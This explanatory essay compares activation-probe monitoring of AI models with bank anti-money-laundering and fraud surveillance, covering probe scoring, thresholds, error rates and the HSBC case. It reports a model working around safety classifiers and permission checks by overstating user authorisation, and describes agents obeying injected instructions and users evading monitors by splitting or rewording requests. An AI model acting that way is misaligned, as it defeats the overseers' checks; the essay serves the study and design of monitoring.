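# Running monitors of AI internals at scale: what financial crime surveillance teaches

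## How probes and bank monitoring systems turn activity into alerts

Activation monitoring supervises a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, by reading the numbers the model computes internally while it handles a request. A small classifier called a probe turns those numbers into a score for one property of the exchange, such as whether the user wants help with a cyberattack. A score above a set threshold raises an alert. Researchers first used probes to study how models work. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes how AI companies now also use them to monitor live products for misuse.

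A company that runs a probe on all its traffic gets a stream of alerts and has to decide which ones deserve attention, who will review them and what to do next. Banks have had the same task since the 1990s. The law requires them to monitor customers' payments for signs of money laundering and to report what looks suspicious. This is called anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring. The duty comes from recommendations that the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental standard-setter, first issued in April 1990. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) describes how most banks then moved from inspecting payments by hand to automated platforms that produce alerts in bulk.

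### From activations to a score

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model represents it as a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's activation at that layer. To build a probe, a developer picks one layer, often near the middle of the stack. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B for *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*.

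The simplest probe is linear. It holds one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant. Write x for the activation, w for the weights and b for the constant. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, sums the products, adds b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function:

score = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of +3 gives 0.95, and a total of −4 gives 0.02. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the score rises the further an activation lies along it. The method works to the extent that the model represents the property along such a direction, which is roughly true for some concepts.

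To set the weights, developers collect texts labelled "harmful" or "harmless", run them through the model, save the activations, and adjust w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Formally, they minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply as the probe assigns more probability to the wrong label. Real examples of the worst requests are scarce, so developers usually have another language model write them. They may not need many, since *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) puts the requirement for a linear probe at tens to hundreds of labelled examples.

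The probe scores every token, and an exchange may run to thousands of tokens, so the developer needs a rule for combining the scores into one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and each totals −4 except for the ten in a harmful passage, which each total +3. The mean total is −3.93, which the sigmoid turns into 0.02, so averaging hides the harmful passage. Taking the maximum instead gives 0.95, but it would also give 0.95 to a harmless prompt in which a single token happened to total +3.

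An exponential moving average is a compromise that updates a running value at each token by averaging the new token's total with the previous running value. The prompt's score comes from the highest running value. The ten-token passage raises this value almost to +3, for a score of 0.95, while the stray word raises it only to −0.5, for a score of 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, only the passage raises an alert. Other rules include scoring only the last token and using an "attention" probe, which learns how much each token should count.

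The best rule depends on what the probe is looking for. McKenzie and colleagues looked for high-stakes conversations, those where a model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. The mean was among their three best rules, and the last token was consistently poor. They attribute this to the stakes often depending on the whole conversation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for requests about biological weapons, where the dangerous part may be a small fraction of a long prompt. The mean did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, and the moving average did much better.

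### Why probes are cheap

The same 2025 Anthropic study argued that probes could make monitoring less expensive. Anthropic had been guarding its models with separate classifiers, themselves language models, that read the text of each exchange. This worked, but using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. A probe avoids most of that expense because it reads activations the main model already computes in order to answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes these activations as normally "used, then discarded". The probe adds little more than one weighted sum per token.

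Cunningham and colleagues tested how much accuracy would be lost by saving this compute. They trained several kinds of monitor on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building bioweapons. They then tested the monitors on several thousand harmful prompts, including 2,500 from red-teamers, people who try to break a system's safeguards in order to test them. The moving-average probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model. Retraining just the model's final layer as a classifier worked better, slightly outperforming a separate classifier that used 25%. They put the probe's own compute at 0.1%, but only as an illustration, because the true figure depends on confidential details of the model.

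They also tried putting a cheap monitor in front of an expensive one, an arrangement known as a cascade. Its cost on harmless traffic is simple to work out:

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the fraction of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. If a probe costs 0.1% of the main model, the second monitor costs as much as the main model itself, and the probe passes on 5% of harmless prompts, then monitoring adds 5.1% to the bill instead of 100%. With the best first stages, the researchers cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. The red-teamers behind the test prompts had been attacking other models, though, with no knowledge of these probes, so the result says little about an attacker who sets out to fool the first stage.

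Outside Anthropic, McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models acting as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Google and Anthropic have since reported using probes on live traffic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work at Google DeepMind informed the deployment of misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini. At Anthropic, a linear probe screens all the traffic of the system that guards Claude and passes suspicious exchanges to a heavier monitor. Together they add about 1% extra computation. Anthropic also added probes for cyber misuse when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities* that these probes flag misuse while the model is responding.

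### Text monitors, and the two jobs of a monitor

Probes compete with separate classifiers called text monitors, which read the user's input, the model's answer or its written reasoning, but not its activations. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are well-known examples. A text monitor can in principle move from one model to the next, since every model produces text, whereas a probe is tied to one version of one model because, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) explains, it depends on how that version arranges its internal representations. Text monitors' alerts are also easier to check, because a reviewer can read the same text the monitor read. Nobody can read several thousand numbers per token that way, so a reviewer has to go back to the text to check a probe's alert too.

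Either kind can do two different jobs. One is to catch users who misuse a model. Google uses probes to look for people seeking help with cyberattacks. Anthropic uses classifiers for the same purpose on Claude Fable 5, one of its 2026 models. When they detect a cyber request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 takes over.

The other job is to catch a model that misbehaves when its user has done nothing wrong. Researchers have built probes for deception and for whether an assistant followed its instructions. Anthropic has monitored activations on a large scale in transcripts of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, and it also monitors the models its own staff use. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored from Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes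 by overstating what the user had authorised.

Banks divide the work in a similar way. Transaction monitoring watches customers, and separate controls watch employees.

### One payment through a bank

In an invented example, the owner of a small café deposits $9,000 in cash into her business account, her fourth deposit of about that size in two weeks. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, so people with criminal cash often split it into sums just under that amount, a practice bankers call structuring.

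The deposit first enters the bank's core payment system. The monitoring platform usually gets it later, in a daily, weekly or monthly batch, and runs its scenarios over that batch. A scenario is a rule written to catch one known pattern of crime, together with its thresholds and the group of customers it applies to, so the same deposits might trigger an alert on a student's account but not on a supermarket's. The FFIEC, a US council of banking regulators, describes typical rules in its examiners' manual. The manual's section on reporting under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, gives the example of a filter for cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, a range that includes the café's deposits. It also describes the easy mistake of setting a structuring filter to fire only when a day's cash exceeds $10,000, which misses people who deliberately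 stay below that amount.

In addition to fixed rules, some platforms compare an account with its own history or with similar customers, and adapt as data accumulate. An account's history can be misleading, however. A check-cashing business should withdraw large amounts of currency to pay its customers. If one had always deposited currency instead, its activity would look normal compared with its own history, and only a comparison with other check-cashers would show that it was unusual.

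When the café's deposits match the scenario, the platform raises an alert. A teller's suspicion or a police inquiry can also start the process. In the largest banks, according to Redhead, up to three levels of staff may handle the alert. The first level clears out obvious false alarms. The second treats the alert and any related ones as a case and looks for real grounds for concern, sometimes by asking the customer or another bank for information. The third investigates at length with more data and better tools. An analyst at any level can dismiss the alert, for example if the café catered four weddings that fortnight and the invoices agree with the deposits. The analyst's recorded decision is the alert's disposition.

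If the deposits still look wrong, the investigators may send the customer's file to the team that vets clients, or recommend filing a suspicious activity report (SAR), which goes confidentially to the government. A person or committee authorised to file makes the final decision. The bank does not have to establish that anyone committed a crime, which is a matter for law enforcement. The filing deadline runs from the judgement that the activity is suspicious, not from the alert. In its manual, the FFIEC tells banks to record their reasons when they decide against filing, but *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators' New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) summarises newer guidance in which the regulators say that no rule requires this.

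An AI lab uses a probe where a bank uses a scenario. A compliance officer can read a scenario and say what it is for, but a probe's weights are thousands of numbers fitted to examples, so the surest way to learn what the probe detects is to test it on more examples.

### Before the payment or after it

The café's money was in the account before any monitor examined it, which is normal in AML work. The international standard requires banks to report suspicious transactions but not to stop the payment, although a small but growing number of financial technology firms screen in real time. The Dutch central bank's guidance for payment companies, *Post-event transactie monitoringsproces bij betaaldienstverleners*, distinguishes the two approaches as pre-transaction monitoring and post-event monitoring.

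Card fraud is the main example of the first. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system of five layers, modelled on one in routine use. The payment terminal checks the PIN, the balance and whether the card is blocked. Blocking rules then refuse plainly fraudulent payments. The real rules are confidential, but an illustrative one denies any internet purchase from an unsecured website. Both steps happen within milliseconds, before the card company authorises the payment. After a payment goes through, two more layers score it, one using rules written by experts and the other a statistical model trained on past fraud. One illustrative rule gives a score of 0.95 to a purchase made less than an hour after another on a different continent. In the last layer, investigators call cardholders about the riskiest payments and block any card that a thief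 has used.

Systems score transactions at different times. The five-layer design does so just after authorisation, which the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* calls near real time. That is too late to stop the purchase being scored but early enough to prevent the next one. Visa says it scores each transaction in about one millisecond, and its *Authorisation Solutions* offers the score to the cardholder's bank for use in the authorisation decision.

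A monitor that blocks payments before they go through has to be very precise, because each false alarm stops an honest customer's purchase. One that sends payments to an investigator can make more mistakes, but if it makes too many, investigators start ignoring it. Probes can work either way. Kramár and colleagues describe a probe on the user's prompt whose alert can trigger a safeguard in place of the normal answer, much as a bank's rule blocks a card payment. A lab can also let the answer go out and review the alert later, as a bank does when it refers a payment to an investigator.

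Another advantage fraud teams have over AML teams is that victims report fraud. Investigators can settle whether a payment was genuine by phoning the customer, and cardholders dispute many of the frauds that the system missed. If a payment goes undisputed for some weeks, the system counts it as genuine and uses it for training. Money laundering produces no such complaints, and Redhead found that the authorities give banks limited feedback on whether their reports were useful. An AI lab looking for bioweapons requests is in much the same position as an AML team, since a user who gets a forbidden answer has no reason to report it.

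### How to measure a monitor's mistakes

Four numbers describe how well a monitor separates harmful items from harmless ones, and people often confuse them. For example, a monitor might check 1,000 exchanges or payments, 20 of which are harmful.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all items that are harmful, is 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The detection rate, the share of harmful items that raise an alert, is 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that raise an alert, is 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision, the share of alerts raised by harmful items, is 15 of 64, or about 23%. More than three-quarters of the alerts in the table are false alarms, even though the monitor flags only one harmless item in twenty.

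Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. McKenzie and colleagues report that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. They concluded that neither probes nor most of the alternatives could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, but that probes could serve as a first filter, where a false alarm only leads to a second check.

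Precision also depends on the base rate. Half of the conversations in those researchers' test sets were high-stakes, and at that base rate a probe that catches 43% of high-stakes conversations with a false positive rate of 1% has a precision of about 98%. On traffic where one conversation in a hundred is high-stakes, the same probe's precision falls to about 30%. Precision on a balanced test set therefore doesn't predict what share of the alerts in reviewers' queues will be correct.

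The detection rate is the hardest of the four to measure in practice. A reviewer who checks all 64 alerts can estimate precision, but the five harmful items the monitor missed are among the 936 that nobody checked.

Banks and AI researchers define "false positive rate" differently. Banks use it to mean the proportion of alerts that investigators judge to be neither unusual nor suspicious, which is one minus precision if the investigators' judgement is taken as the truth. Redhead puts this proportion at roughly 70 to 95%. The monitor in the table has a false positive rate of 77% by the banks' definition and 5% by the one AI researchers use.

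## Is bank surveillance a good model for AI labs?

The case for copying the banks is an argument from analogy. It has four premises:

- Banks and AI labs both look for rare harmful acts in a huge volume of legitimate traffic.
- Both face people who change their behaviour to avoid detection.
- In both, the firm pays for the monitoring while other people suffer most of the harm, so the firm is tempted to look less.
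- The monitoring that regulators made banks do has worked.

The argument's conclusion is that AI labs should copy bank surveillance. Rarity, adaptation and skewed incentives would make the two problems alike, but they wouldn't make the banks' solution a good one. The conclusion depends mostly on the claim that bank surveillance worked, which is also the claim with the least evidence.

### How alike the problems are

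The easiest similarity to defend is that banks and AI labs both look for rare events. Redhead estimates that banks report fewer than one in 20,000 (0.005%) of the transactions they monitor. Anthropic found misbehaviour by Claude Mythos 5.1 in under 0.01% of monitored completions, although that figure concerns the model's conduct rather than its users'. At such rates, even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms. If one exchange in 20,000 were high-stakes, only about one in 470 alerts from the best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested would be correct.

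The banks' figure counts only reports, however, and nobody knows how many unreported payments involve crimes. By value, laundering is not rare. *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011), a study by the UN's drugs and crime office, estimated that $1.6 trillion was available for laundering in 2009, or 2.7% of the world's output. Launderers also spread a scheme over many payments, often at several banks, so that each payment looks ordinary. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent is alarming on its own, but someone can hide a cyberattack the way launderers hide a scheme, by dividing it into twenty innocent-looking coding tasks and sending them from different accounts. A probe that scores one exchange at a time has trouble detecting such an attack, just as a bank has trouble detecting laundering from single payments.

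In both fields, people also adapt to controls. Università della Svizzera italiana's *Money laundering* (2025) describes research by Fabrizio Colella, Keith Maskus and Alessandro Peri on stricter rules in Caribbean tax havens. The rules reduced offshore links, but laundering in the United States increased, through property and front companies with few employees and inflated revenues. Similarly, if one lab refuses a user, that user can try another lab's model or an open one that runs without a monitor.

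AI users can probably adapt to monitoring faster than money launderers can. Banks keep suspicious activity reports secret from customers, so a launderer may never learn which deposit triggered one. A chatbot user whose prompt is blocked sees the result within seconds and can reword it.

There is some evidence that banks are tempted to monitor less. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) cites research suggesting that banks relax their AML controls when profits decline, and take on more criminal clients as a result. One vendor's specialist told Redhead that handling an alert typically accounts for over 90% of its cost. The obvious way to save money is therefore to raise fewer alerts, and US authorities have fined banks for capping alerts at the number their investigators could handle. Probes cost so little to run that a lab's costs would also come mainly from reviewing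 alerts and annoying honest customers. A lab loses no money on the day it misses a bioweapons request, unlike a bank that misses card fraud, which often has to refund the customer.

Fines can correct this temptation or overcorrect it. *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) summarises a 2011 model by the economist Előd Takáts, in which banks that face heavy fines for reporting too little protect themselves by reporting almost anything, and the authorities can no longer find the useful reports among the rest. Takáts called this crying wolf, and compliance officers call the results "defensive reports". A law that punished labs for every missed case, but never for a worthless report, would give them the same incentive.

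### Did bank monitoring reduce crime?

Nobody has shown that bank surveillance worked, and several measures of its results are dismal. UNODC estimated that authorities seize and freeze much less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, probably around 0.2%, or about $3.2 billion of the $1.6 trillion it estimated for 2009. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) put the policy's impact on criminal finances below 0.1% and its compliance costs at more than a hundred times the sums recovered. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying amounts, with about $3 billion intercepted each year out of $3 trillion in criminal funds, at a cost to businesses of more than $300 billion.

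Some estimates for the European Union are higher. A report covered in Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion* estimated that seizures equal 2.2% to 4.4% of the yearly revenue of nine criminal markets. That range is probably too high because the revenue figures are too low.

The reports that banks file fare little better. In a 2017 survey, *From suspicion to action*, the EU's police agency Europol found that only about 10% were likely to have immediate investigative value. Former senior police officials interviewed for a 2019 study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, guessed 1 to 2%. Redhead, who cites both figures, notes that such numbers are largely anecdotal because the authorities don't usually trace what happens to a report. There is a proper count for the separate reports that US banks must file on large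 cash transactions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that law enforcement accessed about 5.4% of those filed in the government's portal from 2014 through 2023, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024).

A country can't count on convicting more money launderers by having its banks file more reports. Jensen and colleagues compared the number of reports filed in 28 EU countries between 2006 and 2014, when reports per head grew by almost 240% on average, with convictions in the following years. At first, countries with more reports seemed to have more convictions, although convictions rose less than proportionally. The relationship disappeared when the researchers compared each country with itself over time and allowed for the general upward trend across Europe.

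Fracassi and colleagues tested whether improvements in anti-money-laundering (AML) controls reduce crime. They compared countries under review by the Financial Action Task Force with countries that were not, because strict and lax countries differ in too many ways for a simple comparison to prove much. The task force reviews each country about once a decade, on a schedule set long in advance, and countries make most of their AML improvements around the time of a review. Detected money-laundering cases rose by 31% after a review, but drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption and fraud showed no measurable change within four years.

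Seizures are an imperfect measure of bank reporting because they depend on a whole chain of institutions. If a bank reports the right customer but the police never open the file, the money still counts as missed. Investigators also use reports as an archive, not just as a source of tips. The IRS, the US tax authority, says that almost 89% of the criminal investigations it ran in the 2025 fiscal year had bank filings associated with the main subject, while 11.7% began with such a filing. The 89% figure can overstate how useful the filings were, because it includes the routine cash reports that anyone with a cash business accumulates, and a filing may exist without having helped the case.

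The reply that matters most is deterrence. As Fracassi and colleagues point out, the share of money seized leaves out the criminals who never tried to launder it and the extra trouble and expense for those who did. They cite a study of Colombia in which tougher enforcement reduced deposits by criminal entities, though lending to unrelated businesses fell too. But deterrence is very hard to measure, because the police only record the schemes they detect:

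recorded cases = actual schemes × detection rate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that launderers run 1,000 schemes a year and the authorities detect 5% of them, which gives 50 cases. New controls then reduce the number of schemes by a fifth and raise the detection rate to 8%. The authorities now record 64 cases, a rise of 28%, although laundering has fallen by 20%. They would also record 64 cases if the controls had deterred nobody and raised the detection rate to 6.4%, so the case count alone can't show whether laundering fell. A lab whose probe raises fewer alerts each month has a similar problem, because misusers may have given up or learned to phrase their requests differently.

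The totals are also uncertain. UNODC asks readers to treat its estimates with caution, and Pol concedes that the data are too poor for definitive findings. Fracassi and colleagues say that noisy crime data or the short four-year window could have hidden a real effect. So the evidence doesn't establish that AML monitoring fails, but more than thirty years after the first international standards, it doesn't support the premise that monitoring worked either. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, says in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* that there is no reliable evidence that the growing volume of reports has materially reduced laundering. Banks have an interest in saying so, because they pay for the reports, but independent researchers have not found such evidence either.

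A lab therefore has little reason to copy the whole system for its results, but better reason to study its failures. When a regulator penalises a bank, it often publishes what the bank failed to monitor, for how long, and who knew. These findings are far more specific than anything known about the crimes that monitoring prevented. Regulators rarely publish accounts of banks whose monitoring went well, so the findings can show how monitoring fails but not how often. The lessons hold even if AML never reduced crime, because they depend only on banks and labs having similar traffic, opponents and incentives.

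### Where the analogy breaks down

Banks and labs lack different information. A bank checks who its customers are when they open an account, but it rarely knows why they make a payment. The café owner's deposits look the same whether the cash came from catering weddings or selling drugs. A lab can read a request for malware in full but often knows little about the sender beyond an email address. A security tester hired to attack a company's network may type the same words as a criminal. The lab's reviewers need evidence about the person, so a bank's procedures for checking identity will help them more than its procedures for establishing the purpose of a payment.

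A lab can also use a probe to stop an act before it is complete. AML monitoring mostly produces information for others to act on, and much of its poor record may come from what the police do, or don't do, with that information. A lab can withhold an answer without involving the police, so with equally accurate monitors it could prevent more harm than a bank does. This advantage shrinks if the user can get the same answer elsewhere, or if the harm comes from many answers that are each harmless alone.

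AI labs sometimes monitor for misconduct by the model itself. Training could in principle change the activations a probe reads so that the probe misses the misconduct, a problem banks don't face with payments. The nearest equivalent in a bank is a dishonest employee, and Redhead's study of transaction monitoring does not cover staff surveillance.

Probes also need more upkeep than bank rules. A filter for cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000 still selects the same deposits after the bank replaces its computers, as long as the data arrive intact. A probe is built for one version of one model, so a lab has to retest and perhaps retrain it after every update. Some banks have reviewed their settings only once or twice a year, which would be too slow for a lab that updates its models every few months.

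The law also treats banks and AI labs differently. Banks have a general duty to report suspicious customers, and US law generally protects them from being sued by those customers for doing so. AI labs have no such general duty or protection, although narrower rules cover particular material, such as images of child sexual abuse. A lab that suspects a user of planning an attack must decide for itself whether to tell anyone, and whom. But it also has no reason yet to file defensive reports.

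### How fraud teams and AML teams learn from their mistakes

Fraud teams soon learn from cardholders' complaints whether they were right. Sanctions teams can check whether a customer is the person on the list. But "launderers don't leave a calling card," as one specialist told Redhead, so AML teams have no such check.

The Treasury agency that receives banks' reports can't give banks comprehensive feedback on them. GAO's explanation, quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022), is that law enforcement agencies largely don't collect data on how they use the reports or whether the reports affected a case.

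Redhead describes banks that use machine learning to rank new alerts by their resemblance to old ones, treating investigators' past decisions as the correct answers. Such a system learns what investigators tend to escalate, which may differ from what launderers do. If investigators have always dismissed one kind of laundering as harmless, the system will rank it low, and fewer people will look at it in future. A fraud model can make the same mistake, but customers' complaints will expose it.

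The Wolfsberg Group considers direct feedback from the authorities the best sign of a report's value. Without it, the group suggests using other signs, such as how complex the investigation was or whether it identified a network. Banks that understand the value of their reports can then also look at those that began with a referral from front-line staff, to see what the automated system missed. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50 to 60% of these referrals lead to a report, compared with 2 to 10% of automated alerts, because staff have already ruled out many innocent explanations. However, referrals can only reveal crimes that somebody noticed.

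Whether AI misuse is more like fraud or laundering depends on whether a victim reports it to the lab. If a model deletes its user's files, the user will notice and complain, much as a cardholder would about a fraudulent charge. If a criminal uses a model to write a scam, the victim may complain to a bank or the police, but neither is likely to know which model wrote the message. For the misuse that labs worry about most, such as help with a pathogen, labs remain in the position of an anti-money-laundering (AML) team, which can't rely on victims to report the crime.

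Unlike banks, AI labs hear about false alarms from users. A customer whom a bank wrongly reports will normally never find out, but a biologist whose ordinary question triggers a block knows at once and may complain or cancel her subscription. A lab that listened only to its users would hear many reasons to raise the threshold and almost none to lower it.

Labs can also label what they find more easily than banks can. A bank investigator may be unable to tell from a list of payments whether the money is criminal, but a reviewer at a lab can often tell from reading an exchange whether the request was dangerous, without waiting for an arrest or a conviction. These judgments are enough to correct many of a probe's errors, even if the lab never learns what the user did with the answer.

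## Writing alert rules and setting thresholds

Every monitor needs a description of what it should detect and a threshold for raising an alert. A bank writes the description as a rule, while a lab usually trains a probe to learn it from examples. Either can set the threshold too high without noticing, because a monitor that rarely fires gives reviewers little work and users no reason to complain.

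### How a bank builds a scenario

A bank begins with a risk assessment, a written account of how criminals could use its products, given the customers and countries it serves. A bank whose customers include many cash businesses would list structuring, for example, and one that handles payments for foreign banks would list transfers from countries with weak controls. Staff then check which of these risks the existing scenarios cover and write new scenarios for the rest.

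A scenario has to describe the crime in terms of data the bank holds. Payment records don't show whether a customer split up cash deposits in order to avoid the reporting limit, so the bank has to use a proxy such as "three or more cash deposits of $7,000 to $10,000 within 14 days", which the café owner's four deposits would match. The number of deposits, the range of amounts and the length of the period are the scenario's parameters, which the bank can adjust.

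The bank sets alert thresholds separately for each group of similar customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it wants to flag unusually large monthly cash deposits, and that 1% of all customers deposit more than $20,000. A single threshold at $20,000 would flag every supermarket and miss a student who deposits $15,000. Separate thresholds for the top 1% of each group might be $2,000 for students and $400,000 for supermarkets. These thresholds only identify unusual deposits, most of which are innocent.

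The bank therefore tests on both sides of the threshold, which compliance staff call the line. In above-the-line testing, investigators review alerts that only just fired. If they dismiss nearly all of them, the bank can probably raise the threshold without missing much suspicious activity. In below-the-line testing, they review a sample of customers who fell just short of the threshold. Say 5,000 customers fell just short last month, and investigators would have reported 12 of the 200 they reviewed. That is 6%, so the bank probably missed about 300 reportable customers. A bank has to be willing to act on such a result. When U.S. Bank's below-the-line tests turned up suspicious activity, the bank stopped running them.

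A bank can find nothing suspicious in a random sample of customers below the line and still be missing many suspicious ones. If a share α of these customers were suspicious, the chance of finding none in a random sample of m would be (1 − α)^m. For α = 5% and m = 59, that chance is just under 5%. So after 59 clean files, the bank can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the customers below the line are suspicious. If there are 5,000 such customers, nearly 250 could still be suspicious.

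Nor can this kind of testing reveal a missing scenario, since a pattern that no rule describes has no threshold to test around.

### HSBC's scenarios, thresholds and data

HSBC's UK bank went wrong at almost every step. In December 2021, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined it £63,946,800 for weaknesses that lasted from March 2010 to March 2018. The bank's automated systems monitored hundreds of millions of transactions a month. HSBC did not dispute the findings and received a 30% discount for settling early.

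HSBC had too few scenarios. According to *HSBC fined*, a summary by the consultancy Avyse Partners, its retail and commercial business ran the same six from 2002 to 2016, although its own policy called for yearly reviews. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists patterns that the systems did not adequately flag, including repeated payments in round amounts, several cheques written in place of one large one, and changes in a customer's behaviour over time. The FCA found that until 2014 HSBC had not considered whether its scenarios covered the relevant risks.

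According to the regulator's decision notice, quoted in *Learning points from the HSBC fine* (Harrop, 2022), some of HSBC's thresholds also made it "almost impossible" for a scenario to identify suspicious activity. On a list of the bank's controls, such a scenario would look the same as one that worked. HSBC did not properly test or update its thresholds before 2016, and Mishcon de Reya adds that there were too many to test.

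HSBC also used suppression rules, which cancel alerts that other rules would have raised, but did not understand what some of them did. The National's *UK slaps HSBC with $85.2m fine for anti-money laundering failures* (2021) describes a 2011 suppression rule that stopped all alerts of one kind in Wales. The bank later had to file 1,780 suspicious activity reports that it had missed. This number is the clearest measure of damage in the case, because the bank itself found these customers suspicious once it looked.

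Finally, HSBC did not check that the data entering its systems were complete and accurate. Money Laundering Bulletin's *HSBC fined UK£63.9m for catastrophic transaction monitoring failings* quotes the notice's conclusion that transactions worth billions of pounds were "either monitored incorrectly or not at all". One customer's account showed sustained unusual activity from July 2014 to March 2017, while he was in prison for smuggling cigarettes, but the activity raised no alerts.

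Avyse Partners says that HSBC introduced the replacement scenarios without adequate risk assessments, and that flaws in their design produced a large backlog of alerts, which delayed reports of suspicious activity. The old scenarios had produced too few alerts, and the bank hadn't properly tested either set before using it.

The case doesn't show how much laundering HSBC missed, and the bank rated 84% of its customers as very low risk. But a lab could repeat most of these mistakes. It might run an excellent probe for bioweapons and none for fraud, and testing the bioweapons probe wouldn't reveal that a fraud probe was missing.

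### Why a good probe can make a poor alarm

Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The measure is convenient because it doesn't require a threshold, but a working monitor needs one.

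A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch no harmful prompts at the false alarm rate a lab can accept. Suppose a lab tests a monitor on 100 harmless prompts and a handful of harmful ones. Eight of the harmless prompts, perhaps questions from biologists, score higher than every harmful prompt, and the other 92 score lower than every harmful prompt, so the AUROC is 0.92. If the lab can accept false alarms on only 5% of harmless prompts, it has to set the threshold above at least three of those eight, which puts it above every harmful prompt too.

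Something similar happened in an experiment in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026). The experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out tasks with software tools while an attacker hides instructions in the data a tool returns. Gao ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, ten times on each case. The monitors read the model's activations just after it received the planted instruction and predicted whether it would obey.

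A monitor that averaged the activations over the whole request reached an AUROC of 0.92 across individual runs. Gao had set its threshold on separate cases, aiming for false alarms in no more than 5% of cases. At that threshold, the monitor caught none of the 38 test cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once. Raising the false-alarm limit to 10% let it catch four.

A second monitor, which read only the last token, had the opposite problem. Its threshold was set to allow false alarms in 10% of cases, but it produced them in 18.7%, and a version combined with a text monitor produced them in 20.0%. The two caught 53% and 58% of the harmful cases. If the test cases had been of the same kind as those used to set the threshold, a false alarm rate as high as 18.7% would have occurred by chance about once in 570 tries. Gao concludes that the two sets of cases differed.

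The experiment covered one small model and one type of attack, and its 38 harmful cases fell short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance, so it doesn't show that probes make bad alarms in general. On a set of high-stakes prompts, adding activations to a simple text monitor raised detection from 38% to 64% at the 5% budget. Still, the results show that a lab can't judge a probe's usefulness from its AUROC.

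A probe with a higher AUROC can be a worse alarm. Gao retrained a probe that predicts refusals, concentrating on the highest-scoring harmless items, which cause false alarms. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its detection rate rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. The same approach failed at the 5% budget, where detection dropped from 72% to 57%.

A single overall false-positive rate can also hide higher rates for particular users. On AgentDojo, the text monitor raised false alarms in 2.7% of all cases at its 5% threshold, but in 14.3% of those involving Slack, the workplace chat service. There were only two false alarms, both in Slack tasks, but the same problem is why banks use different thresholds for students and supermarkets.

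### Repeated checks and small samples

Part of the gap between a probe's test results and its performance as an alarm arises because researchers tend to count false alarms per item, such as a prompt or a tool call, while the user experiences them per task. One task may include many items, each of which could trigger a false alarm.

Suppose the monitor wrongly flags a harmless item with probability p. It stays silent on one item with probability 1 − p, and on n independent items with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore:

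1 − (1 − p)^n

If a monitor has a 5% false-positive rate per step and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a ten-step task is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%. Over 20 steps it is 64.2%. To keep false alarms to 5% of ten-step tasks, the lab would need a false-positive rate of about 0.5% per step.

The steps in a real task are rarely independent. A harmless task that looks alarming at one step, such as cleaning up a company's old malware samples, will probably look alarming at the next. The same few users then get most of the false alarms, and the rate per task is lower than the formula gives. Without assuming anything about dependence, Gao can say only that the rate for ten steps lies between 5% and 50%. The remedy is to calibrate on whole tasks, using the highest score each harmless task reaches to set the threshold.

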